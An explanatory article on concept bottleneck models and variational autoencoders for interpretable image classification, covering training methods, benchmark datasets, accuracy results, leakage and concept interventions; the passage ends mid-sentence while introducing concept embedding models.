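# Concept bottleneck models and variational autoencoders as concept learners for interpretable image classification

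## Classifying images through features a person can name

Concept bottleneck models and variational autoencoders are two kinds of neural network that reduce an image to a short list of features. A simple classifier can then use those features to assign the image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a bird species or a grade of disease. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) learns features that people named and labelled before training, such as "hooked beak" or "narrow joint space". A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns its features without labels, by compressing images and rebuilding them, and people try to name the features afterwards. Researchers turned to both because ordinary image classifiers do not provide such a list of features.

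### From pixels to a class

An ordinary neural classifier takes in an image, written x, as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in a grey picture and three for each pixel in a colour one. A knee x-ray of 512 by 512 pixels is 262,144 numbers. The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The true class label is usually written y and the predicted one ŷ.

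Training sets the weights using a loss function, a formula that compares a prediction with the correct answer and gives a larger number the worse the prediction is. For a graded quantity such as the severity of arthritis, the loss can be the squared difference between the two. For a choice among classes, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. A model that gave the correct class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, while one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many thousands of images. This is called "end-to-end" training because one loss at the output shapes every layer.

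That loss does not directly constrain the values computed between the input and the final scores. Two networks with quite different internal features have the same loss if their final scores agree, so training need not produce a separate unit for wing colour. Information about wing colour may end up spread over hundreds of units, each of which also responds to other things.

A researcher can search for a concept after training with a linear probe, a weighted sum of one layer's outputs fitted to predict the concept. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) fitted such probes to networks trained end to end and compared them with networks trained on the concepts from the start. On bird photographs, the best probes got about 9% of the yes-or-no concepts wrong, against 3% for the concept-trained networks. On knee x-rays, the average correlation between predicted and true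 concept values was 0.72 for the probes and 0.84 for the concept-trained networks. The comparison somewhat favours the concept-trained networks, because a probe relies on features learned for a different objective, and a linear probe can miss information that a layer encodes nonlinearly. The results still show that concepts are harder to recover after training than to build in. Koh and colleagues also note that even an accurate probe may give no clear way to change one concept alone and see whether the network's prediction changes, a limit that better probes would not remove.

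### Two steps instead of one

The alternative is to split the classifier into two functions. The first, g, turns the image x into k numbers, and the second, f, turns those numbers into a class prediction, so that ŷ = f(g(x)). In a strict bottleneck, f receives only the k numbers, and k is small. Koh and colleagues used 10 for the knee x-rays and 112 for the birds.

Because g has already extracted the features from the image, f can be simple. The most common choice is a linear classifier, which has one weight for each pair of feature and class. To score a class, it multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. A person can inspect the weights directly. If the weight between "hooked beak" and "albatross" is large and positive, a higher beak score raises the albatross score by a known amount. With 112 features and 200 species there are 22,400 weights, too many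 to take in at once, but each class uses only 112. f does not have to be linear, and for the x-rays Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network. In either case, inspecting f is informative only to the extent that the features mean what their names suggest.

In a CBM, the k numbers are predicted values for a list of concepts that people fix before training. The predictions are written ĉ and the true concept labels c. In a VAE, the numbers are latent variables, written z. *Is Disentanglement All You Need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) describes the assumption behind this line of work, that a few underlying factors, drawn at random, determine each image and that a model can try to recover them from the images alone. After training, the third latent variable might follow the size of an object, or size and colour together, or nothing that anyone has a word for. A person can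 find out by changing that variable, holding the others fixed and looking at the images the model produces.

The distinction between c and z is less sharp than the separate symbols imply. Kazhdan and colleagues argue that when a person labels the factors behind a photograph, the labels record how that person perceives the factors, since nobody has access to the process that produced the picture. They conclude that such labels are concepts, and that a VAE trained with some of them is learning concepts too. The argument is sound for photographs. For computer-generated images, however, researchers can check a generative factor (a property that varied when the images were produced) against the program's settings, without relying on a person's judgment.

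Three kinds of training data go with these methods.

| Each training example holds | Method that learns from it |
|---|---|
| (x, c, y): image, concept labels, class label | concept bottleneck model |
| (x, y): image and class label | ordinary end-to-end classifier |
| x: image alone | variational autoencoder |

A CBM needs concept labels only during training. Once trained, it predicts the concepts from the image alone. A VAE used as a classifier also needs some (x, y) examples to learn the second step, from z to y. Other methods fall between these two. Kazhdan and colleagues tested a VAE that learned from pairs of images differing in only a few factors, and a method that extracted concepts from an already trained (x, y) classifier using 500 labelled images.

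### Codes that are distributions

A VAE also differs from a CBM in that it produces a probability distribution for each latent variable, almost always a Gaussian, or bell curve. A Gaussian is defined by its mean μ, where the curve peaks, and its standard deviation σ, which measures its spread. About two thirds of draws fall within one standard deviation of the mean. The smaller σ is for a latent variable in an image's code, the more precisely the code specifies that variable's value. The standard Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

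To train such a model one needs a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and VAEs use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Take two distributions, P and Q. Draw a value from P, work out how many times more probable that value is under P than under Q, and take the logarithm of the ratio. The KL divergence from P to Q is the average of that logarithm over many draws. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it becomes large when P often yields values that are very rare under Q. For a Gaussian compared with the standard Gaussian it has a short formula:

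KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A code with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has a KL divergence of zero from the standard Gaussian. Moving the mean to 2 raises the divergence to 2. Keeping the mean at 0 and narrowing σ to 0.1 gives about 1.8, so narrowing the distribution raises the divergence, as moving its mean does. The KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it depends on the order of the two distributions. With the wide Gaussian as P and the narrow one as Q, it is about 47, because most draws from the wide Gaussian land where the narrow one has almost no probability.

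The loss of a VAE is the sum of a term that measures errors in rebuilding the image and a KL term that pulls every image's code towards the standard Gaussian. If every image's code were exactly the standard Gaussian, the KL term would be zero and the code would hold no information about which image it came from.

### The images behind the evidence

Most of what researchers know about these methods comes from a handful of image datasets, whose differences limit what each can be used to prove. In three of them, the generative factors are known because a program or a machine set them. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), released to test methods that learn without labels, contains white shapes on a black background. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) shows a coloured object in a coloured room. MPI3D shows an object on a robotic arm in three versions: a crude simulation,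 a realistic simulation and pictures of the real apparatus. *Function Contrastive Learning of Transferable Meta-Representations* (2020) lists MPI3D's factors.

| Collection | Factors, with the number of values each takes | Images |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape 3, scale 6, orientation 40, horizontal position 32, vertical position 32 | 737,280 |
| 3D Shapes | floor hue 10, wall hue 10, object hue 10, scale 8, shape 4, orientation 15 | 480,000 |
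| MPI3D | object colour 6, object shape 6, object size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, two arm rotations 40 each | 1,036,800 in each version |

The number of images in each row is the product of the numbers of values. In dSprites and 3D Shapes every combination occurs exactly once, so the factors are statistically independent: knowing an object's shape gives no hint of its size. That makes it possible to score a latent variable against the truth. It also makes these collections unlike the world, where beak shape and plumage come in packages. (Matthey and colleagues count colour as a sixth factor of dSprites, but its only value is white.)

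Nobody knows all the properties that produced a photograph of a bird, a face or a patient, so datasets of such photographs offer human judgements about them instead. CelebA, for instance, consists of photographs of celebrities' faces with yes-or-no labels for attributes such as eyeglasses or a smile. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) uses it to test whether removing a concept from a trained model also removes a misleading correlation that the model had learned.

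The bird collection, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 or CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has 312 yes-or-no attributes for things like wing colour and beak shape. A single crowdworker with no special knowledge of birds supplied each label, so the labels are noisy. For example, some workers marked a species' belly as red while others marked it as rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues removed much of this noise by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, all crows are given that label. They then dropped every attribute that was present in fewer than 10 species, which left 112. Because of the vote, all training images of a species share the same concept labels, so c describes the typical bird of that species even when the wing is hidden or the bird is a female with different plumage.

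The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which followed people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used a version with 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, where each observation is one knee at one visit. The class label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the standard measure of severity on x-rays, which runs from 0 to 4. The concepts are features that radiologists consult when they assign the grade, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and here each knee has its own values. Koh and colleagues dropped 8 of the 18 features because they were absent from at least 95% of the training images, which left 10.

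Some of these expert labels are assumptions. For most features, radiologists recorded values only for participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, the data set has zeros, on the assumption that the features were absent. A model's "concept accuracy" on the x-rays therefore partly measures its agreement with these assumed values. The zeros also made grades 0 and 1 almost impossible to distinguish using the concepts, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades.

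### Attribute-based recognition in 2009 and its return

The two-step scheme is older than the name "concept bottleneck". In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) used it to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as gender, hair colour and eyeglasses, ran them on both photographs and gave the two lists of scores to a final classifier. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions, this cut the error rate by 23.92% relative to the best earlier method.

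Three online workers judged each image, and Kumar and colleagues kept a label only if all three agreed. This gave them over 125,000 labels in a month for less than $5,000. The accuracy of their trait classifiers on held-out images ranged from 64% for wavy hair to over 95% for smiling. Their second system gave an early sign of what a list of nameable traits leaves out. Its features were likenesses to parts of particular people's faces, such as a mouth like that of a given reference person. These features needed no attribute labels and captured cues that are hard to put into words. They cut the error by 26.34%, slightly more than the named traits did, and the two sets together cut it by 31.68%.

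Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, also used named features to recognise kinds of animal for which they had no training images. Their system learned to predict attributes such as shape and colour from pictures of other animals, and a person then described the new animal in terms of those attributes. A network can learn "striped" from pictures of tigers and use it to help recognise zebras, but it cannot learn what the label "zebra" refers to without images labelled "zebra".

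Lampert and colleagues assembled the Animals with Attributes dataset for their experiments. *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), the download page at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), lists 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attribute values for each kind. The values came from an older table of how strongly people associate each attribute with each animal. Such a table needs 4,250 entries, whereas labelling every picture separately would have taken about 2.6 million. As with the majority vote on the birds, the labels describe the species rather than the individual picture.

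End-to-end networks soon overtook these systems in accuracy. According to Koh and colleagues, the attribute approach survived mainly where training images were scarce, and the field came to expect readable intermediate features to reduce accuracy. From 2018 on, deep networks with a concept layer reappeared for particular tasks, including diagnosing retinal disease and answering questions about images. Koh and colleagues then gave the design its present name and a general recipe, which is to resize a layer of an existing network to one unit per concept and add a loss that ties each unit to its concept. On the birds and the x-rays, the resulting models came close to ordinary networks in accuracy or matched them, which did much to revive interest. More recent systems often take their concept scores from models trained on images and text together, so they don't need hand labelling, but Kazmierczak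 and colleagues object that such scores often fail to reflect the concept they are named after.

Research on VAEs developed largely separately from this work, with its own benchmarks and vocabulary. Kazhdan and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2021 and knew of no earlier systematic comparison.

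## How a concept bottleneck model is trained on labelled concepts

Koh and colleagues built each CBM by altering an existing image network, Inception-v3 for the bird images and ResNet-18 for the knee x-rays. Both networks came with weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. The researchers resized one late layer to k units, one per concept, and gave the layers above it no other input. In the bird model, a single linear layer then computes 200 species scores from the 112 concept units.

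In a CBM, each bottleneck unit has its own loss, which compares the unit's output with one concept label. This loss, rather than the layer's shape, makes a unit stand for a concept such as "hooked beak". The comparison network, which Koh and colleagues call the standard model, has a layer of the same width but trains only on class labels, so nothing ties its units to particular concepts.

For a yes-or-no concept, the unit outputs a logit, ℓ, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), turns the logit into a probability p, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2.2 becomes 0.9. The loss is −ln p if the concept label is "present" and −ln(1 − p) if it is "absent". In the bird data, "absent" labels outnumber "present" ones by about nine to one on average, so a network could reach a fairly low loss by giving every concept a low probability. Koh and colleagues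 therefore gave the "present" labels more weight. The x-ray concepts are grades, so for these they rescaled each concept to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and used the squared difference between prediction and label as the loss.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting g, which predicts the concepts, and f, which predicts the class from them. In the formulas below, xᵢ, cᵢ and yᵢ are the image, concept labels and class label of training example i, and j indexes the concepts. L_C is the loss on one concept, and L_Y is the loss on the class.

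Independent training fits each function to the true labels, without reference to the other:

g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

Once the model is in use, there are no true concept labels, so f receives the predictions g(x) instead. These predictions can be wrong or uncertain, and f was not trained on such values.

Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to its predictions:

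f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Sequential training lets f adjust to g's errors. Suppose that g often misses webbed feet because the birds are standing in water. A sequentially trained f can learn to put less weight on that concept, while an independently trained f cannot.

Joint training fits both functions at once:

f and g minimise Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

Here the class loss also shapes g, so the concept predictions can move away from the concept labels wherever that improves the class prediction. The researcher chooses a positive weight λ, which sets how strongly training penalizes this. A rise of 0.1 in the summed concept loss cancels a fall of 0.1 in the class loss when λ = 1, but a fall of only 0.001 when λ = 0.01.

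As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the result is the standard model, with k units that can encode anything. As λ grows without limit, no improvement in class prediction can outweigh a worse concept prediction. The concept labels alone therefore determine g, f is trained to predict the class from g's output, and the result is the sequential model.

Koh and colleagues tried a range of values for λ and kept the one with the best class accuracy among models that still predicted the concepts well. This gave λ = 1 for the x-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds. Because the sum for the birds runs over 112 concepts, λ = 0.01 gives the concepts a combined weight of 1.12, against 1 for the class. The x-rays have only 10 concepts, and λ = 0.01 was too low for them. The concept units' outputs were so far from their labels that replacing them with the true values made the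 predicted grades slightly worse.

When the concepts are yes-or-no, the schemes also differ in what f takes as input. An independently trained f learns from zeros and ones, so it takes probabilities. In the sequential and joint models, Koh and colleagues connected f to the logits. Connecting f to probabilities instead in a joint bird model raised its species error from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that the sigmoid makes training harder because it squashes large differences between logits into small differences between probabilities.

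### A worked example

Take an independently trained model with three concepts and two classes, and suppose that training has produced these weights:

| | Black wings | Hooked beak | Webbed feet | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cormorant | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2.5 |
| Crow | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 |

During training, f received only true concept labels as input. A cormorant has all three properties, so its input was (1, 1, 1), which gives a cormorant score of 3.5 and a crow score of −0.5. A crow has only the black wings, so its input was (1, 0, 0), which gives a cormorant score of −1.5 and a crow score of 2.5. The model turns the two scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The right class gets a probability of 0.98 in both cases.

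Now a new photograph arrives, and g predicts black wings with probability 0.9, a hooked beak with 0.2 and webbed feet with 0.7.

Cormorant: 1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7 − 2.5 = 0.4

Crow: 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.7

The difference of 0.3 gives crow a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.3)), or 0.57, so the model narrowly predicts crow. A person can trace this result to the individual concepts. The webbed feet add 1.4 to the cormorant's score and take 1.4 from the crow's. The hooked beak should have been the strongest evidence for a cormorant, but the model gives it a probability of 0.2, so it adds only 0.6. Anyone who can see the photograph can check whether the beak is hooked.

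### Accuracy on knees and birds in 2020

Koh and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the knee x-rays and on the bird photographs. They put each knee patient's images in only one of the training, validation and test sets. The errors on held-out images are below. The knee errors are root mean square errors, measured on a grade scale from 0 to 3 for the class and in standard deviations for the concepts.

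| Model | Knee grade error | Bird species error | Knee concept error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.093 (probe) |

On the knee X-rays, all three CBMs had a slightly lower grade error than the standard model, though for the independent one the difference is within the variation between training runs. Radiologists grade knees by the same features that the bottleneck predicts, so a model that predicts them well has most of the information it needs to predict the grade.

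The independent and sequential models misidentified about 24% of the birds, against 17.5% for the standard model. Joint training closed most of that gap, with an error of 19.9%. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicts the species and the concepts side by side, without passing one through the other, and its species error was the lowest of all, at 16.2%. So the concept labels themselves helped, and the loss of accuracy came from forcing the whole prediction through 112 numbers. However, a side-by-side network can't be used to test how a concept affects the class, because changing a predicted concept doesn't change the species prediction.

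The probes did worse on the birds than their concept error of 9.3% suggests, because most concepts are absent from most birds, which makes a low error easy to reach. The F1 score is a fairer measure because it ignores correct "absent" answers. It reaches 1 when a model finds every concept that is present and reports none that are absent. The CBMs averaged 0.92 and the probes 0.77. On the knees, Koh and colleagues also probed a self-explaining neural network, which learns supposedly interpretable features without concept labels. Its concept error was 0.676, almost the same as the standard model's 0.680.

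### Training on fewer images

Concept labels give a network more to learn from in each image, so a CBM might need fewer images. Koh and colleagues tested this by retraining the models on random subsets of the data. On the knee images, a sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the data matched the standard model trained on all of it. On the bird images, the independent and sequential models were less accurate than the standard model at every dataset size, while the joint model was slightly more accurate than the standard one when images were scarce. To save computing time, they reused the settings that had worked best on the full data for every run, so the results may understate how well some models could do with little data.

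Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a much simpler case, in which both steps are linear. An image consists of d numbers, the k concepts are weighted sums of them plus noise of variance σ_C², and the target is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise of variance σ_Y². As the training set becomes very large, the excess error of an independent bottleneck (the part due to having only finite data), divided by that of direct regression from image to target, is at most

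((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is 0.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the target, the bound rises to about 0.5. A bottleneck therefore helps most when there are few concepts and people can label them more reliably than the target. The derivation assumes that the concepts capture all the information in the image that is relevant to the target. That is a reasonable approximation for arthritis grades, but much less so for classifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes.

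### Changed backgrounds

A classifier can also go wrong by relying on something that often appears with the class. Ducks usually appear on water, so a network trained on such pictures may recognize the water instead of the duck. To test whether a bottleneck protects against this, Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place, with one randomly chosen kind of place per species. They then reshuffled the places for the test, so black-billed cuckoos, which had all appeared on forest paths during training, now appeared in coffee shops.

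The standard model's species error was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent CBMs and 49.6% for the sequential CBM. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to species sharing concepts. Many species have black wings, so the training images for "black wings" have many different backgrounds, and the background is little help in predicting that concept.

The protection was only partial, as the CBMs still misclassified nearly half the birds, and their concept error was about 7%, roughly twice that on the ordinary photographs. The test also suits the method, because each background was paired with exactly one species and so could not be paired with any single concept. If most birds with webbed feet had stood on water, the CBMs could have learned water as a misleading cue for "webbed feet". Koh and colleagues call it a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary list of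 concepts to make a model more robust.

### One set of labels for each species

The majority vote removed noise from the bird labels, but it also gave every training image of a species the same 112 concept labels. A network that recognises the species can get all 112 right without finding the beak or the feet in the picture, so a low concept error on the birds does not show that it can find them. This may also explain why the joint model had the lowest concept error on the birds and the highest of the three on the knees. Training on the species should improve concept scores when the species determines every concept label. This shortcut does not exist on the knees, where each image has its own labels.

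Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the voted labels with what the crowdworkers had recorded for each photograph. The two agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that was absent from the voted labels, for instance because only the males of the species have it. In the rest, the voted labels include a concept that the worker did not see, often because the bird's pose or something in front of it hid that part.

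Some of this disagreement is the workers' error, since each photograph had only one annotator. Saralajew and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the labels that workers had marked as definite, about 55% of them, and agreement rose only to 84%. This does not settle how much of the disagreement is error, because a worker can be sure and still be wrong, for example in calling a rufous belly red. Still, a model that reported only what each picture shows could hardly agree with the voted labels 97% of the time, as Koh and colleagues' models did. When Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint CBM on the voted labels, its concept accuracy was 95% against those labels and 81% against the per-image ones.

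They also looked at where in the image the evidence for a concept lies. An ordinary CBM mixes information from the whole image, so they built a model in which each concept score comes from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. When this model was trained on voted labels, the strongest evidence was near the correct body part for 80% of head concepts, but for only 21% of wing concepts and 1% of tail concepts. Most of the evidence for wings and tails came from the head, which is the most distinctive part of many species. With per-image labels, the figure fell to 59% for heads and rose to 39% for wings, but reached only 8% for tails, so better labels did not solve the problem for small parts at the edge of the bird.

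Wrong labels are only part of the cause. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, trained CBMs on computer-generated pictures of three playing cards, with the cards as concepts and poker hands as classes. Every concept label was correct and every labelled card was visible. In one version, each class always showed the same three cards. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, but maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction showed that for most cards the model was not relying on the card in question. For example, the two and the four of hearts always appeared together, so the model could not learn to tell them apart and could label both correctly without doing so. When the hands varied, 70% to 80% of the positive influence for most concepts fell on the right card.

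The bird labels lie between these two cases. All images of a species get the same set of concepts, but each concept belongs to at least 10 species, in different combinations. Without that overlap, the concept names could become meaningless. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) examines a CBM with machine-made labels, in which a concept can count as present only in images of the class it was proposed for. With random words in place of real concepts, this CBM was almost as accurate on the birds as an unrestricted network, using only one or two concepts per prediction. Learning such a "concept" amounts to learning the class. When any image could receive any concept, accuracy dropped substantially with both random words and real concepts.

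### Accuracy on the birds in 2026

Koh and colleagues' figures date from 2020, and researchers still use the same bird images as the main test for CBMs. Newer results vary with the image network and the labels. Saralajew and colleagues retrained the joint model with ResNet-18, a smaller network than the original Inception-v3. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, kept Inception-v3 and compared ordinary CBMs with a version that ranks the concepts by how much information each adds about the species. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports results for several standard variants as baselines for a new training penalty. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, built CBMs on features from CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, and let the model select a small set of concepts for each image.

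| Source | Model | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | joint, Inception-v3 | 80.1% |
| Saralajew and colleagues | joint, ResNet-18 | 72.6% |
| Saralajew and colleagues | the same, trained on per-image labels | 58.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | sequential, Inception-v3 | 69.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | ranked concepts, Inception-v3 | 73.2% |
| *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* | three standard variants | 63.9% to 65.0% |
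| Panousis and Marcos | selected concepts, smaller CLIP network | 73.5% |
| Panousis and Marcos | selected concepts, larger CLIP network | 80.0% |

None of the recent CBMs in the table beats the 2020 joint model, and most fall well short of it. Differences in set-up probably explain part of the gap. For example, Koh and colleagues retrained their final bird models on the training and validation images together, while Saralajew and colleagues held back 1,000 images. Results vary so much between papers that a difference of two or three points is weak evidence that one method is better. The 2020 finding that a CBM nearly matches an ordinary network is also less secure than it looked, because *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports 91.9% for its unrestricted network, some 27 points above its standard CBMs.

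The best of them reached 80.0% with the larger of two CLIP networks, 6.5 points higher than with the smaller one. The share of selected concepts that were correct hardly changed, from 33% to 34%, so the gain probably came from better image features rather than better concepts.

The concept labels carry much less information than these accuracies suggest. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the true concept labels for each image, without the photographs, and the best identified 37.5% of the birds. A CBM trained on photographs can legitimately do better because its scores can express degrees, such as a slightly hooked beak, that a yes-or-no label cannot. It can also do better by encoding information about the species beyond the named concepts in its concept scores, which is known as leakage.

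Panousis and Marcos show that higher classification accuracy can accompany less accurate concepts. They trained their concept predictors on the per-image labels for all 312 attributes. An extra layer, trained on the class labels, then selects which concepts to use for each image. This makes the bottleneck looser than in Koh and colleagues' design, because the choice of concepts can itself carry information about the species. In the model that reached 80.0% accuracy, only 34% of the selected concepts were among those the annotator had marked as present. Another selection method on the same CLIP network reached 77.5% accuracy, and 54% of its selected concepts were correct.

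## Correcting a concept and watching the prediction change

When a CBM gets a concept wrong, a person can overwrite the predicted value and see how the class prediction changes. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. It has three steps:

1. Choose one or more concepts.
2. Replace their predicted values in ĉ and leave the others as they are.
3. Run f again on the edited list.

In the cormorant example, g gave "hooked beak" a probability of 0.2 and the model narrowly predicted crow. If a person sees in the photograph that the beak is hooked and sets the value to 1, the image does not pass through g again, so the new prediction takes almost no computing time.

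Cormorant: 1 × 0.9 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.7 − 2.5 = 2.8

Crow: 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 1 − 2 × 0.7 + 0.5 = −0.1

The model now predicts cormorant with probability 0.95. With a linear f, the effect of a correction is easy to work out beforehand. The beak's weights for the two classes differ by 4 and its value rose by 0.8, so the cormorant's score rose by 3.2 relative to the crow's. Raising "black wings" from 0.9 to 1 would have changed the gap between the scores by only 0.1.

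A person can also enter a value they know to be false, to find out what the prediction depends on. For example, a radiologist might learn that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had predicted a normal joint space. Latent traversals in VAEs are similar, but they produce images instead of a new class prediction.

An intervention changes only a number inside the model, so it cannot show that a concept causes the class in the real world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong "swelling" value can still improve the predicted grade, because swelling is good evidence of arthritis. But reducing a patient's swelling would not necessarily reduce the arthritis.

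### Simulated corrections on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues simulated interventions rather than testing them with people. They copied the true concept labels into the model, as if a person who always knows the right answer had corrected it. On the knee x-rays, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order, chosen on separate validation images. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the grade error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the labels came from a single radiologist, so Koh and colleagues suggest that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but they say only studies with people could establish this.

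The gain depended on the training method. With all ten concepts corrected, the independent model had the lowest error, although it had been slightly worse than the others before any correction. Its f had learned from true concept labels, which an intervention also supplies.

Corrections also helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer network f with a linear one, even though the models had been about equally accurate beforehand. They could not explain this. The result is inconvenient because a linear f is the easiest kind to inspect. It also means that good concept and class accuracy do not guarantee that corrections will work well.

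In the sequential and joint models for the bird images, f takes logits, and a label of "present" does not correspond to any particular logit. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced each corrected concept's logit with a percentile of the logits its unit had produced on the training images, using the 95th if the concept was present and the 5th if it was absent. They also corrected related concepts together, since a person who can see the wing colour can answer all the yes-or-no questions about it at once.

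Corrections raised species accuracy substantially in the independent and sequential models, but only after several groups of concepts were corrected. The groups were corrected in random order, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. The joint model, which had been the most accurate CBM without corrections, did not improve. A joint model whose f took probabilities as input did improve, but it started from a higher species error. Leakage is one reason corrections can fail, because overwriting a logit destroys any extra information it carries.

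Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic. Their simulated person corrected a concept only if the relevant part of the bird was visible, but never made a mistake. The corrected values were also the majority-vote labels, so each correction in effect gave the model part of the answer.

### Letting one correction update related concepts

In an ordinary CBM, correcting one concept doesn't change the predictions for the others. If a person says that a bird is mainly yellow, the predicted probability of a yellow crown stays the same, although it should rise. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by having the network predict how the concepts vary together.

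For each image, their network outputs a mean logit μ for every concept and a covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the logits. The other entries are covariances, which are positive when two logits tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Suppose that a person corrects concept a, moving its logit from μₐ to ηₐ′. The mean logit of another concept, b, then becomes

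μ_b + (Σ_ab / Σ_aa) × (ηₐ′ − μₐ)

This is the standard formula for updating one variable of a joint Gaussian after learning the value of another. A similar formula handles several corrections at once.

The size of the update depends on ηₐ′, so the method needs a rule for choosing it. Under the percentile rule, confirming that a concept is present can lower its logit and shift related concepts in the wrong direction. This happens, for example, if the 95th percentile is 3 and the network has already output a logit of 4. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead move the logit in the direction of the correction as far as a 99% confidence region allows, which is 2.58 standard deviations for a single concept.

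In the cormorant example, a probability of 0.2 for "hooked beak" is a logit of −1.39, and 0.7 for "webbed feet" is a logit of 0.85. Suppose both logits have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5. Correcting the beak raises its logit by 2.58 and the feet's logit by half as much, to 2.14, which is a probability of 0.89. If f receives that probability along with the corrected beak, the probability of cormorant is about 0.98 instead of 0.95.

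The actual model draws 100 sets of logits from the joint distribution, turns them into zeros and ones, passes each set to f, and averages the resulting class predictions. Vandenhirtz and colleagues chose zeros and ones instead of probabilities to limit leakage. A corrected concept also goes into f as exactly 0 or 1.

Before any corrections, this model identified 69.9% of the birds, compared with 67.7% for an ordinary CBM whose bottleneck also held zeros and ones, so modelling the correlations did not reduce accuracy. Vandenhirtz and colleagues then simulated corrections, starting with the concept whose probability was closest to 0.5. Accuracy rose considerably faster than in the ordinary CBM, and the advantage was clearest for the first few corrections, the only ones a busy person is likely to make.

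They also tested an older way of modelling the correlations, in which the network predicts the concepts one after another, each from the image and the concepts before it. It took 15 times as long to run on new images. It matched or overtook the stochastic model only when nearly all concepts had been corrected, probably because its f had been trained independently. Independent training also gave the best result on Koh and colleagues' knee X-rays when all the concepts were corrected.

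The bird data suit this method well because the species-wide labels make the concepts strongly correlated. The method also did well on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for which CLIP had supplied the labels for 143 concepts. But when the CIFAR-10 concepts were corrected in random order, the first corrections improved the other concept predictions without improving the class prediction. All the corrections in these tests were right by definition. A mistaken correction would spread to related concepts just as a right one does, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues leave the handling of unsure users to future work.

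### A vector for each concept

A single number per concept limits how much f can learn about the image. Concept embedding models (CEMs), introduced in 2022, give each concept a vector, which is a short list of numbers. For concept j, the network computes two vectors from the image, vⱼ⁺ for "present" and vⱼ⁻ for "absent". A small scoring layer turns the pair into a probability pⱼ, and f receives the mixture

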